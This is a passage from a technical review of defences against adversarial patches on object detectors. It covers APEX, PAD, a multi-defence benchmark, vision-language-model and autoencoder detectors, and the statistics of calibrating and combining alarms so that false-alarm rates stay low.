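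*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also uses no patch training. Its authors expect every patch to have content unrelated to its surroundings and, because it comes from another source, a different image quality. PAD measures the first property by comparing neighbouring windows of the image. For the second, it recompresses the image and records how much each pixel changes, since areas with different compression histories change by different amounts. It adds the two resulting maps, keeps the highest values and blacks out the regions they cover. The compression test suits patches pasted into a digital image best. A camera records a printed patch and its surroundings together and compresses them in the same way, so the difference in compression is likely to be smaller in a real street.

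### APEX, from low-confidence boxes to a repaired image

*Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) develops these ideas further in a defence called APEX. A small patch barely affects the statistics of a whole image, so APEX searches only around possible objects. It sends the scene to the target model, keeps every box for the protected class that scores at least 0.1, merges overlapping boxes and cuts out those parts of the image to search. Hiding attacks usually leave a low-scoring box behind, and APEX relies on this, as do the defensive patches of Feng and colleagues.

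The cut-off of 0.1 is a compromise between coverage and speed. At this cut-off, YOLOv3 found 97% of the people in Inria, 89% in a set of infrared street images and 81% in COCO. The people it misses, about a fifth of those in COCO, get no crop of their own. The rule also protects some benign scenes, because APEX does not change an image that contains nothing resembling a person.

APEX then makes two maps of each crop. For the first, it blurs the crop, which weakens natural texture more than the bold shapes of a patch, and calculates the mutual information between neighbouring windows P and Q:

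MI(P, Q) = Σ p(u, v) log [ p(u, v) ÷ (p(u) p(v)) ]

Here u and v are the brightness values of two pixels at the same place in the two windows, p(u, v) is how often that pair occurs, and p(u) and p(v) are how often each value occurs in its own window. High mutual information means the brightness in one window helps predict the brightness in the other. Wang and colleagues expect mutual information to fall sharply where a patch meets its surroundings. They multiply it by a factor between 1 and 1.5 that is highest where the detail is most irregular.

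The calculation doesn't quite match this explanation. Two 64-pixel windows on a plain wall, where every pixel has the same brightness, have a mutual information of 0. In random noise where all 64 values in each window differ, every pair occurs exactly once, and the formula gives log₂ 64 = 6 bits, the highest possible value, even though the windows are unrelated. APEX keeps the regions with high values, so unless its software inverts the map, it picks out busy texture more than unrelated content. The formulas in the PAD paper have the same problem. Most patches are busy, so both methods can still find them, but they may also pick out other busy textures, such as brickwork, leaves and patterned clothes.

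The second map shows edges. APEX measures the strength and direction of brightness changes at three image sizes and highlights places where either shifts abruptly. This helps find patches whose colours blend into the background but whose outlines still stand out.

APEX adds the two maps with equal weight and keeps the highest 15% of values. It then removes small isolated spots and uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a general segmentation model, to outline every region in the crop. A region counts as a patch if the remaining high values cover more than 70% of it. APEX then enlarges the mask slightly and uses LaMa, an inpainting model, to fill it with a plausible continuation of the surroundings.

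Because the method keeps a fixed percentage of pixels, it selects some even in benign scenes. A crop of 200 × 400 pixels always has 12,000 pixels in its top 15%. Only the removal of small spots and the 70% rule can then prevent a false alarm. A logo on a shirt could pass both, because SAM may well outline it as a separate region. PAD also sets its threshold as a percentile of each image's values.

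### How often APEX marks the wrong place

Wang and colleagues measured how well APEX locates three types of patch, and how removing each map changes the results. They counted a patch as found if APEX's mask overlapped it with an IoU above 0.5.

| Patch type | Patches found | False positives | False positives without the edge map | False positives without the blur map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous patterns | 82.4% | 5.6% | 24.0% | 1.3% |
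| Natural-looking | 67.8% | 11.5% | 32.8% | 6.0% |
| Infrared | 66.4% | 19.5% | 35.9% | 12.6% |

The edge map prevents many false positives. Removing the blur map reduces them further, but APEX then finds only 54% to 62% of the patches.

An image counted as a false positive if APEX marked too many pixels outside the real patches. All the images contained patches, so these figures don't measure false alarms on benign scenes. Wang and colleagues tried limits of 1%, 3% and 5% of the image. In an image of 416 × 416 pixels, 1% is about 42 × 42 pixels, enough to cover a distant pedestrian. APEX could well do worse on benign scenes, because without a patch to take up much of the top 15%, all of it falls on ordinary detail.

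The settings also affect false positives much more than missed patches. When Wang and colleagues varied them, the share of patches found stayed between 92% and 97%, while the F1 score ranged from 0.62 to 0.83, mainly because the number of false positives changed. A defender who keeps the original settings for a new camera is therefore more likely to see extra false alarms than extra missed patches.

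Clothing is an obvious source of such errors. In tests of APEX with a printed patch, 4.0% of attacks still worked when the person wore black, 6.3% with stripes and 7.0% with checks. APEX can therefore counter most patches on patterned clothes, but these figures don't measure how often it would erase part of a checked shirt that has no patch.

APEX protects the target model well once it has found the patch. Against a natural-looking patch on YOLOv3, it raised the AP from 22.5 to 78.6, while PAD raised it to 65.4. Its lead was smaller for conspicuous patterns, and SAC or PAD did slightly better in a few cases.

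The main practical obstacle is speed. On one graphics card, the full process took between 6.9 and 9.2 seconds per image, about 70 to 90 times the 100 milliseconds available per frame in traffic monitoring. Eight cards processing different images in parallel reduced the average to 1.2 seconds per image, but each image would still take several seconds, which is too slow for a car that needs to brake. An attack detector that only raised alerts could skip the inpainting and take 3.6 to 6.0 seconds per image.

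### Clean accuracy and protection in one benchmark

Papers on individual defences use different images, patches and target models, so their results are hard to compare. Zheng and colleagues tested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods to make 94 patches for 11 target models and tested each patch on the model it was made for. The table gives the AP50 for detecting people, averaged over all 11 target models. It leaves out DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker, which Zheng and colleagues tested only in a smaller comparison.

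| Defence | How it locates the patch | Enough with query access? | Clean AP50 | AP50 under hiding attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92.70 | 30.74 |
| SAC | trained segmentation network | yes | 92.70 | 60.88 |
| NAPGuard | trained patch finder | yes | 92.68 | 75.94 |
| PAD | image statistics | yes | 91.41 | 76.12 |
| NutNet | failed reconstruction | yes | 89.41 | 76.53 |
| Jedi | dense, irregular detail | yes | 87.86 | 58.85 |
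| LGS | abrupt changes between pixels | yes | 86.64 | 71.58 |
| DIFFender | image-generating model | yes | 86.55 | 56.23 |
| Ad-YOLO | extra "patch" class | no | 92.69 | 63.12 |
| Zmask | unusual activations | no | 90.99 | 56.71 |

Zmask needs the target model's activations. Ad-YOLO normally retrains the target model, but Zheng and colleagues converted its patch boxes into masks for the benchmark, so its scores don't measure its intended use.

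Defences that lost more AP on benign scenes did not generally protect better against attacks. DIFFender had the lowest AP both on benign scenes and under attack. NAPGuard lost almost no AP on benign scenes, and its AP under attack was within 0.6 points of that of NutNet, the best defence. Across the nine defences, the rank correlation between clean loss and AP under attack is about −0.3. With so few defences, this is weak evidence of any trend, but it doesn't suggest that a defender has to give up clean accuracy to gain protection.

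A mask protects the detector only by covering the patch. NAPGuard's masks matched the real patches most closely, but NutNet's less accurate masks disabled slightly more attacks, presumably because a patch often stops working once enough of it is covered.

Even small clean losses matter when attacks are rare. If AP were a plain average over scenes, a defence would raise the overall AP only if the share of attacked scenes exceeded:

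clean loss ÷ (clean loss + gain under attack)

For NutNet, this is 3.29 ÷ (3.29 + 45.79), or 6.7% of scenes. It is 2.8% for PAD, 19% for DIFFender, and well below 0.1% for NAPGuard. NutNet would do better overall than NAPGuard only if about 85% of scenes were attacked. These figures are rough guides, because AP isn't a plain average and missing an attack may do much more harm than missing a pedestrian in a benign scene. They still show that ranking defences only by their results under attack is misleading.

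SAC's perfect clean score should also be treated with some caution, because a defence that never marked anything would get the same score. Against natural-looking patches from an attack called GNAP, SAC's masks hardly overlapped the patches, and the AP was 73.47 with SAC and 73.48 without it. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own, more varied set of patches, its AP against a patch design absent from that set rose from 4.2 to 71.3. The clean AP in the table is for the original version, and a network that marks more patches may also mark more benign regions.

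The results also differ widely between target models, which the averages don't show. NutNet lowered clean AP by 1.1 points for Mask R-CNN but by 8.4 for YOLOv7. Under attack, YOLOv7 scored 65.1 without a defence and 63.7 with NutNet, so the defence made detection worse even on attacked scenes. DIFFender lowered clean AP by 15.9 points for DDETR, a transformer-based object detector. A defence that needs no changes to the target model may be easy to install, but its effect on accuracy still has to be measured on that model.

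Some of the losses come from how Zheng and colleagues set up the test. LGS originally smooths suspicious areas, and Li and colleagues found that this lowered Faster R-CNN's clean AP by only 0.3 points on Inria. Zheng and colleagues had LGS cover the areas completely, as the other defences do, and Faster R-CNN's clean AP fell by 4.1 points. The two tests used partly different images, but covering a harmless region removes much more information than smoothing it. Zheng and colleagues also had to reconstruct parts of DIFFender's software from the paper, so the original might do better.

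Each comparison in the previous section fails against at least one type of attack. Erasing has an advantage over them because it doesn't depend on what the patch is meant to do. Zheng and colleagues also tried a patch that makes the target model detect a person where there is none. PAD and NutNet reduced the AP for these false people to zero on all six target models tested, and NAPGuard reduced it to about 1 or less. SAC was unreliable against this patch and made no useful difference for YOLOv3.

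### How erasing a benign region removes real objects

When a defence covers part of a benign object, the target model has less visual evidence for detecting it. Suppose a man in a boldly patterned coat fills a box 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the defence blacks out everything below his shoulders. The target model may score him below the cut-off and miss him, as in a hiding attack. Or it may draw a box around only the visible part. If that box is 100 × 90 pixels, its IoU with the full box is 0.45, so at a threshold of 0.5 the evaluation counts a missed person and a wrong box.

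PAD tended to mistake people for patches and cover them when Zheng and colleagues tested it on printed patches. They photographed 30 types of patch at several distances, angles and light levels, which gave 540 frames. PAD had been among the best defences on digital images, but many others overtook it on these photographs because of this mistake. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* reports that PAD also covered buildings behind pedestrians.

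The benchmark measures clean AP only for people, so the score doesn't fall when a defence covers a building or erases a traffic light along with the wall behind it. Evaluating a defence for a driving system requires clean AP for every class the system acts on.

The choice of filling makes little difference under attack. Zheng and colleagues compared black, grey and inpainted fillings and found that the quality of the masks mattered much more. On a benign scene, however, inpainting could make a mistake harder to notice. If it replaces a pedestrian with convincing pavement, an operator can't see that something is missing, as they could with a black rectangle.

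A defender can avoid losing objects by keeping all the original boxes and adding any new ones from the covered version, as ObjectSeeker does. This takes a second query and keeps any false objects that an appearing attack created. Alternatively, the defender can use the difference between the two outputs only as an alert. When Hofman and colleagues did this with SAC in the shopping cart, it raised false alarms on about a third or more of benign videos, despite SAC's perfect clean AP in the benchmark. The product packaging in the cart was very different from the photographs of people, so good results on one kind of scene are weak evidence for another.

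### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures in words, can also look for patches. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) gave such models examples from a database of known attacks. The method divides an image into a grid and converts each cell into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. It compares these with the embeddings of 3,500 stored examples using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If any cell is similar enough to a stored example, the method retrieves the closest patches and some attacked images. It shows these to the vision-language model with the new image and asks whether the new image has been attacked.

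With instructions alone, accuracy was 58%, barely better than guessing, since half the test images were clean. With examples of both patches and attacked images, accuracy reached 98% for Google's Gemini 2.0 and 95% for the open model UI-TARS-72B-DPO. Each image took about two seconds.

Accuracy combines missed attacks with false alarms. The test had 200 benign images and 200 attacked ones, so 98% accuracy means eight errors, and the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4%, depending on how many of those errors were false alarms. For UI-TARS-72B-DPO, the range is 0% to 10%. The images came from ImageNet and the patches targeted image classifiers, so the result may not hold for crowded street scenes.

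Kazoom and colleagues also report up to 98% accuracy on APRICOT, a set of 873 photographs of real printed patches. Because every photograph contains a patch, this accuracy is only a detection rate, and a system that flagged every image would score 100%.

The database contains only attacked examples, which could affect results on benign scenes. If a scene resembles none of them, the model receives no examples and relies on the instructions alone. If a poster or colourful shirt in the scene resembles a stored patch, the model receives that patch along with the question, which might make a false "yes" more likely. Adding harmless posters and shirts to the database might help, but the experiments did not test this.

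The similarity threshold determines which of these cases applies. Kazoom and colleagues chose 0.77 and warn that with values near 1, examples are retrieved for nearly every image and the false-alarm rate rises. This warning can't be right for cosine similarity, because a higher threshold admits fewer matches. It would make sense for a distance, so anyone adjusting the threshold should first check whether the software uses a similarity or a distance.

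### Screening images by reconstruction error

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) uses an autoencoder to flag images without covering any part of them. It is meant to find poisoned images in a training set before anyone trains an object detector on it. The method needs only the images, so it could in principle check camera scenes as well.

AutoDetect uses an autoencoder to rebuild an image of 320 × 320 pixels, then averages the reconstruction error over every slice of 25 × 25 pixels. It compares the highest slice error with the errors on a set of clean images and flags the image if that error is above a chosen percentile. Liezenga and colleagues suggest at least the 95th. They trained the autoencoder once, on COCO, and needed only 99 clean images to set the normal range of errors for their own collection of military vehicles.

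They added a patch to a copy of every test image and measured how well the method separated the copies from the originals:

| Images | AutoDetect, AUROC | PAD, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.965 | 0.633 |
| PASCAL VOC | 0.970 | 0.725 |
| Military vehicles | 0.941 | 0.902 |

PAD's low scores on the two larger sets suggest that it is better at locating a patch than at deciding whether there is one. PAD rescales the values in each of its maps so that the highest is always 255. This helps it find the most suspicious place in an attacked image, but removes much of the difference between attacked and benign images. Liezenga and colleagues used PAD's highest remaining value as its score, and the rescaling harms that value most.

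At the 95th percentile, AutoDetect was 95% accurate on PASCAL VOC. Half the images were clean, so its false-alarm rate was at most 10%, but neither the accuracy nor the percentile is enough to work out the exact rate. According to the paper, the normal range comes from the errors of all slices in the clean images. Even without overlaps, an image contains 144 slices. If each had an independent 5% chance of exceeding the threshold, 99.9% of clean images would have at least one that did, which is inconsistent with the reported accuracy. The errors of slices in the same image may be correlated, or the software may use only the worst slice of each clean image to set the range. In the second case, the 95th percentile would give a false-alarm rate of about 5%.

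AutoDetect works best when the slices are the same size as the patch. With slices of 25 × 25 pixels, its AUROC on COCO was 0.965 for patches of that size, 0.80 for patches 20 pixels wide, and 0.53 for patches 15 pixels wide. Smaller slices improved detection of these smaller patches but made larger ones harder to detect. A white-bordered picture of a banana was harder to detect than a checkerboard, which has stronger contrast. All the patches were digital overlays, so the results don't establish how AutoDetect would handle a printed patch in front of a camera.

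## Setting the threshold and combining alarms

AutoDetect flags an image if its reconstruction error lies above a chosen percentile of the errors on clean images. Any attack detector that scores scenes needs such a threshold, and raising it lowers both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate. *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) describes ADAV, a defence for vehicles that compares the target model's output on two video frames half a second apart and searches for a patch only if the difference exceeds a threshold. With YOLOv5s, the difference averaged 25.5 between clean frames (standard deviation 6.2) and 46.9 when one frame contained a patch (standard deviation 4.7). If both differences were normally distributed, a threshold of 39.9 would give a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 93%. A threshold of 44.7 would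 lower the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 68%.

### Calibrating on benign scenes

Real scores may not follow a normal distribution, especially among the rare high scores that cause false alarms. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, avoids this assumption by using only the order of the scores. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version for detecting outliers. The defender scores n benign scenes, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the score at this position as the threshold:

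k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉

Here a is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. The attack detector raises an alert for any new scene that scores above the threshold.

With 99 benign scenes and a = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th-lowest score. A new benign scene is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Five of those places lie above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 5%. In general, this probability is (n + 1 − k) ÷ (n + 1), which never exceeds a.

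The equal chances depend on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration scenes and the new scene is equally likely. Drawing all the scenes at random from the same source ensures this.

Since k cannot exceed n, the rule also requires at least 1/a − 1 benign scenes, which is 999 for a = 0.001. With exactly 999 scenes, the threshold is the highest score. With 998, k would be 999, so the defender could keep to the limit only by never raising an alert. The 99 clean images that Liezenga and colleagues used for military vehicles are too few to support a false alarm rate below 1%.

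None of this requires access to the target model's internals. The scores can come from repeated queries, from a second model or from the image alone. A poor scoring method catches few attacks, but it doesn't raise the false-alarm rate. However, as *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) points out, the method must stay fixed during calibration and use. If a shop chooses the strength of X-Detect's blur by trying it on 999 scenes, it needs other scenes to set the threshold.

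X-Detect compares labels and has no threshold to calibrate. A shop could create a score to threshold by subtracting the class total for the target model's label from the highest class total in the scene processing branch. The score is 0 when the branch's top label matches the target model's, and 0.49 in the earlier example, where wine totalled 1.89 and milk 1.40.

A fixed threshold produces different miss rates in different models. Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, tested two object detectors that raised an alarm if any box reached a confidence of 0.5. One missed 17.3% of the images with fire or smoke, and the other missed 8.4%. To limit misses to 5%, Sandireddy applied the rank rule to images with fire or smoke and obtained typical thresholds of 0.277 and 0.420. Limiting misses to 1% raised the first model's false-alarm rate from 2.3%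 to 9.2%. A defender against patches has less reason to calibrate on misses, because attackers choose the patches and the next attack may not resemble past ones.

### What the guarantee leaves open

The limit a applies on average over the calibration sets a defender might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that this gives little reassurance to someone who has only one set. With 999 scenes and a = 0.001, the true false-alarm rate exceeds x with probability (1 − x)⁹⁹⁹, the chance that none of the 999 scenes comes from the highest-scoring share x of all benign scenes. The true rate therefore has a 37% chance of exceeding 0.1% and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3%. If the set is unlucky, the higher false-alarm rate applies to all the scenes the system checks afterwards.

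Wan and Yang (2026), in *VoteAlign*, use a stricter rule. They take the lowest position k for which the probability of exceeding a is at most δ:

Σ from i = k to n of C(n, i) (1 − a)ⁱ aⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ

For a = 0.001 and δ = 0.05, this requires at least 2,995 benign scenes, about three times as many. Their attack detector protects an image classifier and reads its internal features, but the calibration rule works equally well with query access. Increasing the calibration set from 3,000 to 20,000 images narrowed the range of false-alarm rates across samples from 0.007–0.036% to 0.024–0.031%.

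The false-alarm rate can be correct overall but differ widely between scenes. If a shop's rate is 1%, all the false alarms could come from one product in twenty, which would then trigger an alert 20% of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest calibrating separately for each group. For 20 products and a = 0.01, this takes 99 scenes per product, or 1,980 in total. The groups must be known before the check, though, and the target model's label is unreliable for this because an attacker may have changed it.

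### New cameras, seasons and products

A new camera, a change of season or a new product can break exchangeability. A sharper lens changes the key points that SIFT finds, winter brings low sun and heavy coats, and a new bottle may have a label unlike any in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates give an example of a change within a single day, in which a system is calibrated on morning images and used in the afternoon, when the light is different and more people are eating lunch.

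A threshold calibrated on one kind of image can cause far more false alarms on another. Wan and Yang calibrated several attack detectors on 50,000 everyday photographs for a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, then tested them on other kinds of image. On satellite images, the false-alarm rate of one method, GeoLID, was 56.95%. Recalibrating on 3,000 satellite images reduced it to 0.2%, but the detection rate also fell, from 84% to 29%. Recalibration can restore the false-alarm rate, but it can't make a score useful where the score no longer separates attacks from benign scenes. The effect depends heavily on the score, as VoteAlign raised no false alarms on the same 2,000 benign satellite images with either the original or the recalibrated threshold.

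For gradual changes, a defender can give recent scenes more weight. If wᵢ is the normalised weight of calibration scene i, and εᵢ measures how far its source differs from current conditions (0 for no difference, 1 for a complete one), then:

false-alarm rate ≤ a + 2 Σ wᵢ εᵢ

If all scenes have equal weight and a difference of only 0.05, the limit for a 1% target rises to about 11%. This is a worst case, and nobody knows the exact differences in practice. Discounting old scenes also reduces the amount of usable data. If each scene counts 1% less than the one after it, the total weight never exceeds that of 99 current scenes, so the target can't go below 1%, however long the system runs.

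Reweighting can correct the imbalance if afternoon scenes are too rare in the calibration set, but it cannot help with a product that never appears in the set.

Recent scenes used for recalibration may also contain unnoticed attacks. Suppose ten of 999 calibration scenes are attacks with the ten highest scores, and the target false-alarm rate is 1%. The threshold, the 990th-lowest score, is then the lowest of those ten. The false-alarm rate drops to about 0.1%, but the system misses any later attack that scores below the threshold. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) derives a general bound that also implies that high-scoring attacks in the calibration set make the threshold too high.

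Hennhöfer and colleagues describe a way to detect when the calibration no longer fits. The method converts each score into a p-value, the share of calibration scores at least as high (with 1 added to both the number of such scores and the total). A running value starts at 1, and in one version each scene multiplies it by 0.5 ÷ √p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, while a p-value of 1 halves it. Three scenes in a row with p = 0.01 would raise it from 1 to 125. If each p-value remains valid given all the earlier ones, which a fixed calibration set doesn't strictly ensure, the running value has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 without a real change. Either a new season or a series of attacks could push it to 100, so someone still has to look at the scenes.

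### Requiring two alarms or accepting either

A system with two alarms can raise an alert only when both agree, or when either one fires. For alarms A and B on the same kind of scene:

P(both) = P(A) × P(B), if they are independent

P(either) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both)

Independence means that a false alarm from one doesn't change the probability of a false alarm from the other on the same scene. For detection rates, the same must hold for alerts on attacked scenes. These are the white-box figures for X-Detect's two branches:

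| | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scene processing | 7% | 89% |
| Object extraction | 30% | 98% |
| Both must agree, if independent | 2.1% | 87% |
| Two-stage ensemble, reported | 0% | 88% |
| Either suffices, if independent | 34.9% | 99.8% |

Raising an alarm only when both branches flag an attack removes most false alarms and misses few additional attacks, because each branch detects most attacks and usually does not flag benign products. Accepting an alarm from either branch alone would catch nearly every attack but also flag a third of benign products.

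The close match between 87% and 88% doesn't show that the branches are independent. With rates of 89% and 98%, the share of attacks that both catch must lie between 87% and 89% whatever the dependence. The false alarms are more informative, since the joint rate could be anything from 0% to 7%. The calculation also works for the other tests by Hofman and colleagues, including those in the journal version:

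| Test | Joint false-alarm rate if independent | Two-stage ensemble, reported |
|---|---|---|
| Cart, white-box | 2.1% | 0% |
| Cart, model-agnostic | 2.2% | 2% |
| COCO, YOLOv8 | 3.8% | 6% |
| PASCAL VOC, YOLOv8 | 1.8% | 2.6% |

The reported rate is below the prediction in one test, close to it in another and about 50% above it in the last two. In the cart, each branch may have failed repeatedly on a few of the 20 products. If the two branches failed on different products, the joint rate would be zero. In varied photographs, the same blurred or partly hidden object can confuse both branches. The comparison is only approximate, because some of the ensemble's reported detection rates don't fit a rule that strictly requires both branches to agree.

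Alarms that use the same evidence are much further from independent. Wan and Yang require both a high average score and confirmation by a second classifier that reads the same features. On their own, the two checks raised about 77 and 48 false alarms per 100,000 benign images. If they were independent, both would raise a false alarm on about 0.04 images per 100,000, but they did so on about 29. The second check was still worthwhile because it removed 62% of the first one's false alarms, but multiplying the two rates would have underestimated the joint rate by a factor of several hundred.

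Feng and colleagues raise an alarm if either the canary or the woodpecker detects an attack. The false-alarm rates are 4.9% for the canary alone, 1.4% for the woodpecker alone, and 5.5% for the two combined. Both must therefore have flagged the same benign scene 0.8% of the time, compared with 0.07% if their false alarms were independent. The overlap lowers the combined rate here because two false alarms on one scene count only once.

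A defender can keep the combined false alarm rate of two alarms at or below a limit *a* without assuming that the alarms are independent. If both must fire, calibrating one of them at *a* is enough, because the combined rate cannot exceed the lower of the two individual rates. If either can trigger an alert, limiting each to *a*/2 is enough. Both approaches may lose some detection power. It is usually better to combine the two scores into one and calibrate that score on benign scenes, which already reflect any dependence between the alarms.

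### Waiting for several suspicious frames

On video, an attack detector can check several frames before raising an alert. A detector that wrongly flags 2% of benign frames would raise 720 false alerts an hour at ten frames per second. Requiring three suspicious frames in a row would reduce this to about one every three and a half hours if the frames were independent, since 0.02³ is 0.000008.

Consecutive frames show nearly the same scene, so a checked coat that looks suspicious in one frame will probably look suspicious in the next. If a single frame has a 2% chance of a false alarm, and each false alarm has a 90% chance of repeating in the next frame, the probability of three in a row is 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 1.6%. Waiting for three consecutive alarms is then only slightly better than acting on the first. For the same reason, a thousand frames from one minute of video are a poor substitute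 for a thousand separate scenes when calibrating the threshold.

Waiting for several suspicious frames before raising an alert can also miss attacks. If an attack detector catches a patch in 90% of frames, and its results are independent across frames, it catches the patch in three consecutive frames only 73% of the time. Raising an alert when any three of five frames are suspicious would catch it 99% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 0.008%, also assuming independence.

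Spacing the checks further apart makes them less alike but delays the alert. Three checks half a second apart add one second between the first suspicion and the alert. That delay is acceptable for a shopping cart, but a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 14 metres in that time.

*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) bases the waiting time before an alert on the car's tracker. The tracker keeps an object for a set number of frames after the object detector loses it, so the car still tracks the object during a shorter hiding attack. The method raises an alert only if the suspected attack lasts longer than that.

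Surveillance systems can instead add up the evidence from successive frames. *Online Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos with Asymptotic Bounds* (2020) describes a system that raises an alert when the accumulated evidence passes a threshold, so strong evidence triggers an alert in fewer frames than weak evidence. *Any-Shot Sequential Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020) sets the threshold from the desired time between false alarms, which is easier for an operator to choose than a rate per frame. Both systems look for unusual events, not adversarial patches, and their control of false alarms is only asymptotically accurate.

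The method also assumes that the evidence lasts as long as the attack. ADAV doesn't meet this assumption because its score is high only while the current frame contains a patch and the earlier frame does not. If the earlier frame always lags by half a second, the score falls after half a second even though the patch is still there. AUROC doesn't measure detection delay, so *A Modular and Unified Framework for Detecting and Localizing Video Anomalies* (2021) proposes a metric that combines precision with the average delay.

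### Choosing a response

An acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alert. The main effects of a false alarm are:

| Response | Shop | Surveillance system | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log it | no effect on the customer | recordings to review later | no effect on driving |
| Ask a person | the customer waits for staff | an operator loses time | the driver may be distracted |
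| Withhold the answer | staff scan the product by hand | the system fails to report a real person | the car brakes needlessly or ignores a real object |
| Erase a region | the product may get the wrong label | a real person may disappear from the output | a real pedestrian may disappear from the output |

A system can set a different threshold for each response. With 999 calibration scores, it could log scenes that score above the 950th-lowest, ask a person about those above the 990th-lowest, and act automatically only on those above the highest. The expected false-alarm rates would be at most 5%, 1% and 0.1%, respectively.

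In a shop, how staff handle an alert matters as much as the false-alarm rate. Hofman and colleagues expect a customer wrongly accused of theft to stay away and the shop's reputation to suffer. Asking every flagged customer to rescan the product would be far less offensive but would still take time. A shop with 1,000 customers a day and 20 products each makes 20,000 checks. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, staff would handle 400 false alerts a day, which would take more than 13 hours at two minutes each. At 0.1%, they would handle 20, which would take 40 minutes.

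Surveillance involves many more checks. Fifty cameras with one check per second make 4.32 million checks a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means three false alerts a minute. To limit them to ten a day by calibrating single checks, the operator would need about 432,000 exchangeable benign scenes, so accumulating evidence over time is more realistic.

The operator's answers can also improve the system. In *Continual Learning for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (2020), a person occasionally labels false alarms, and the system adds those frames to its examples of normal video so that similar scenes don't trigger alarms again. But if the operator of an attack detector mistakes a patch for a harmless pattern, the system learns to ignore that patch. The new examples also change the scores, so the threshold needs recalibration.

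In a vehicle, nobody can review an alert before the car has to react. ADAV uses its first alarm only to start the slower search for a patch. A false alarm on a benign scene therefore takes extra computing time, and the car loses part of the image only if the search also makes a mistake. When DetectorGuard raises an alert, it returns no boxes, so the car has to rely on its other sensors or the driver. At ten frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame would cause this 36 times an hour.

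## How much the reported false-alarm rates show

A shop or carmaker can rely on a reported false-alarm rate of 0.1% only if testers measured it on enough benign scenes like those its cameras will record. Some published rates come from a few hundred images or from repeated recordings of the same objects, and others measure something other than alerts on benign scenes.

### What zero false alarms can prove

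Suppose an attack detector has a true false-alarm rate of p, and a tester checks n independent benign scenes. The probability of seeing no false alarm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If the true rate were any higher, more than 95% of such tests would have produced at least one false alarm. The limits for other results follow in a similar way:

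| False alarms seen in n scenes | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n |
| 5 | 10.5 ÷ n |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ n |

The first X-Detect experiment used 100 benign photographs, so even with zero false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could have been as high as 3%. The shopping cart test used 1,700 benign videos. If those videos were independent, zero false alarms would lower that limit to 0.18%.

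Hofman and colleagues round their rates to two decimal places, so the reported zero could still mean eight false alarms in 1,700 videos. With eight false alarms, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 0.85%.

The videos are also far from independent, because they show at most 20 products in one cart, and false alerts tend to recur on the same product. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective number of scenes:

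effective n = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the number of videos per product, and ρ measures how alike the results for one product are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 85 videos of each product and a ρ of 0.1, the 1,700 videos give as much information as about 181 independent ones, and the limit rises to 1.7%. With a ρ of 1, they give as much as 20, and the limit is 14%. Nobody has published ρ for the cart, but it could be estimated from a breakdown of the results by product.

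X-Detect's ensembles had a false-alarm rate of 0% at three levels of attacker knowledge. These three results mostly repeat the same measurement, because Hofman and colleagues describe a single set of benign videos and all three tests used Faster R-CNN models.

The same problem affects the defensive patches of Feng and colleagues, which were trained for each camera location and then raised no false alarms in photographs from 14 situations. If a location either causes false alarms or doesn't, up to 19% of new locations could still cause them, given none in 14.

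In *REAP*, a 2023 benchmark of patches on road signs, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues make a related complaint that physical tests of attacks and defences are usually too small for statistical conclusions. Researchers also can't combine small tests into a large one, because they use different angles, distances, lighting and even printers.

### Rare attacks and many checks

Suppose one shop visit in 10,000 is an attack, and an attack detector has a detection rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 2% per visit. In 10,000 visits, it raises 0.75 true alerts on average and about 200 false ones. Only one alert in 268 is real. In general, if r is the share of visits that are attacks, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then:

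share of alerts that are real = r d ÷ (r d + (1 − r) f)

In a test with equal numbers of attacked and benign visits, 97% of the same attack detector's alerts would be real. Precision and F1 scores from such a test are therefore of little use for predicting how the detector would perform in a shop. Feng and colleagues used more attacked images than benign ones. Kumar and Agarwal's test images include 1,600 clean photographs and 16,000 with patches, so an attack detector that flagged all of them would be right 91% of the time.

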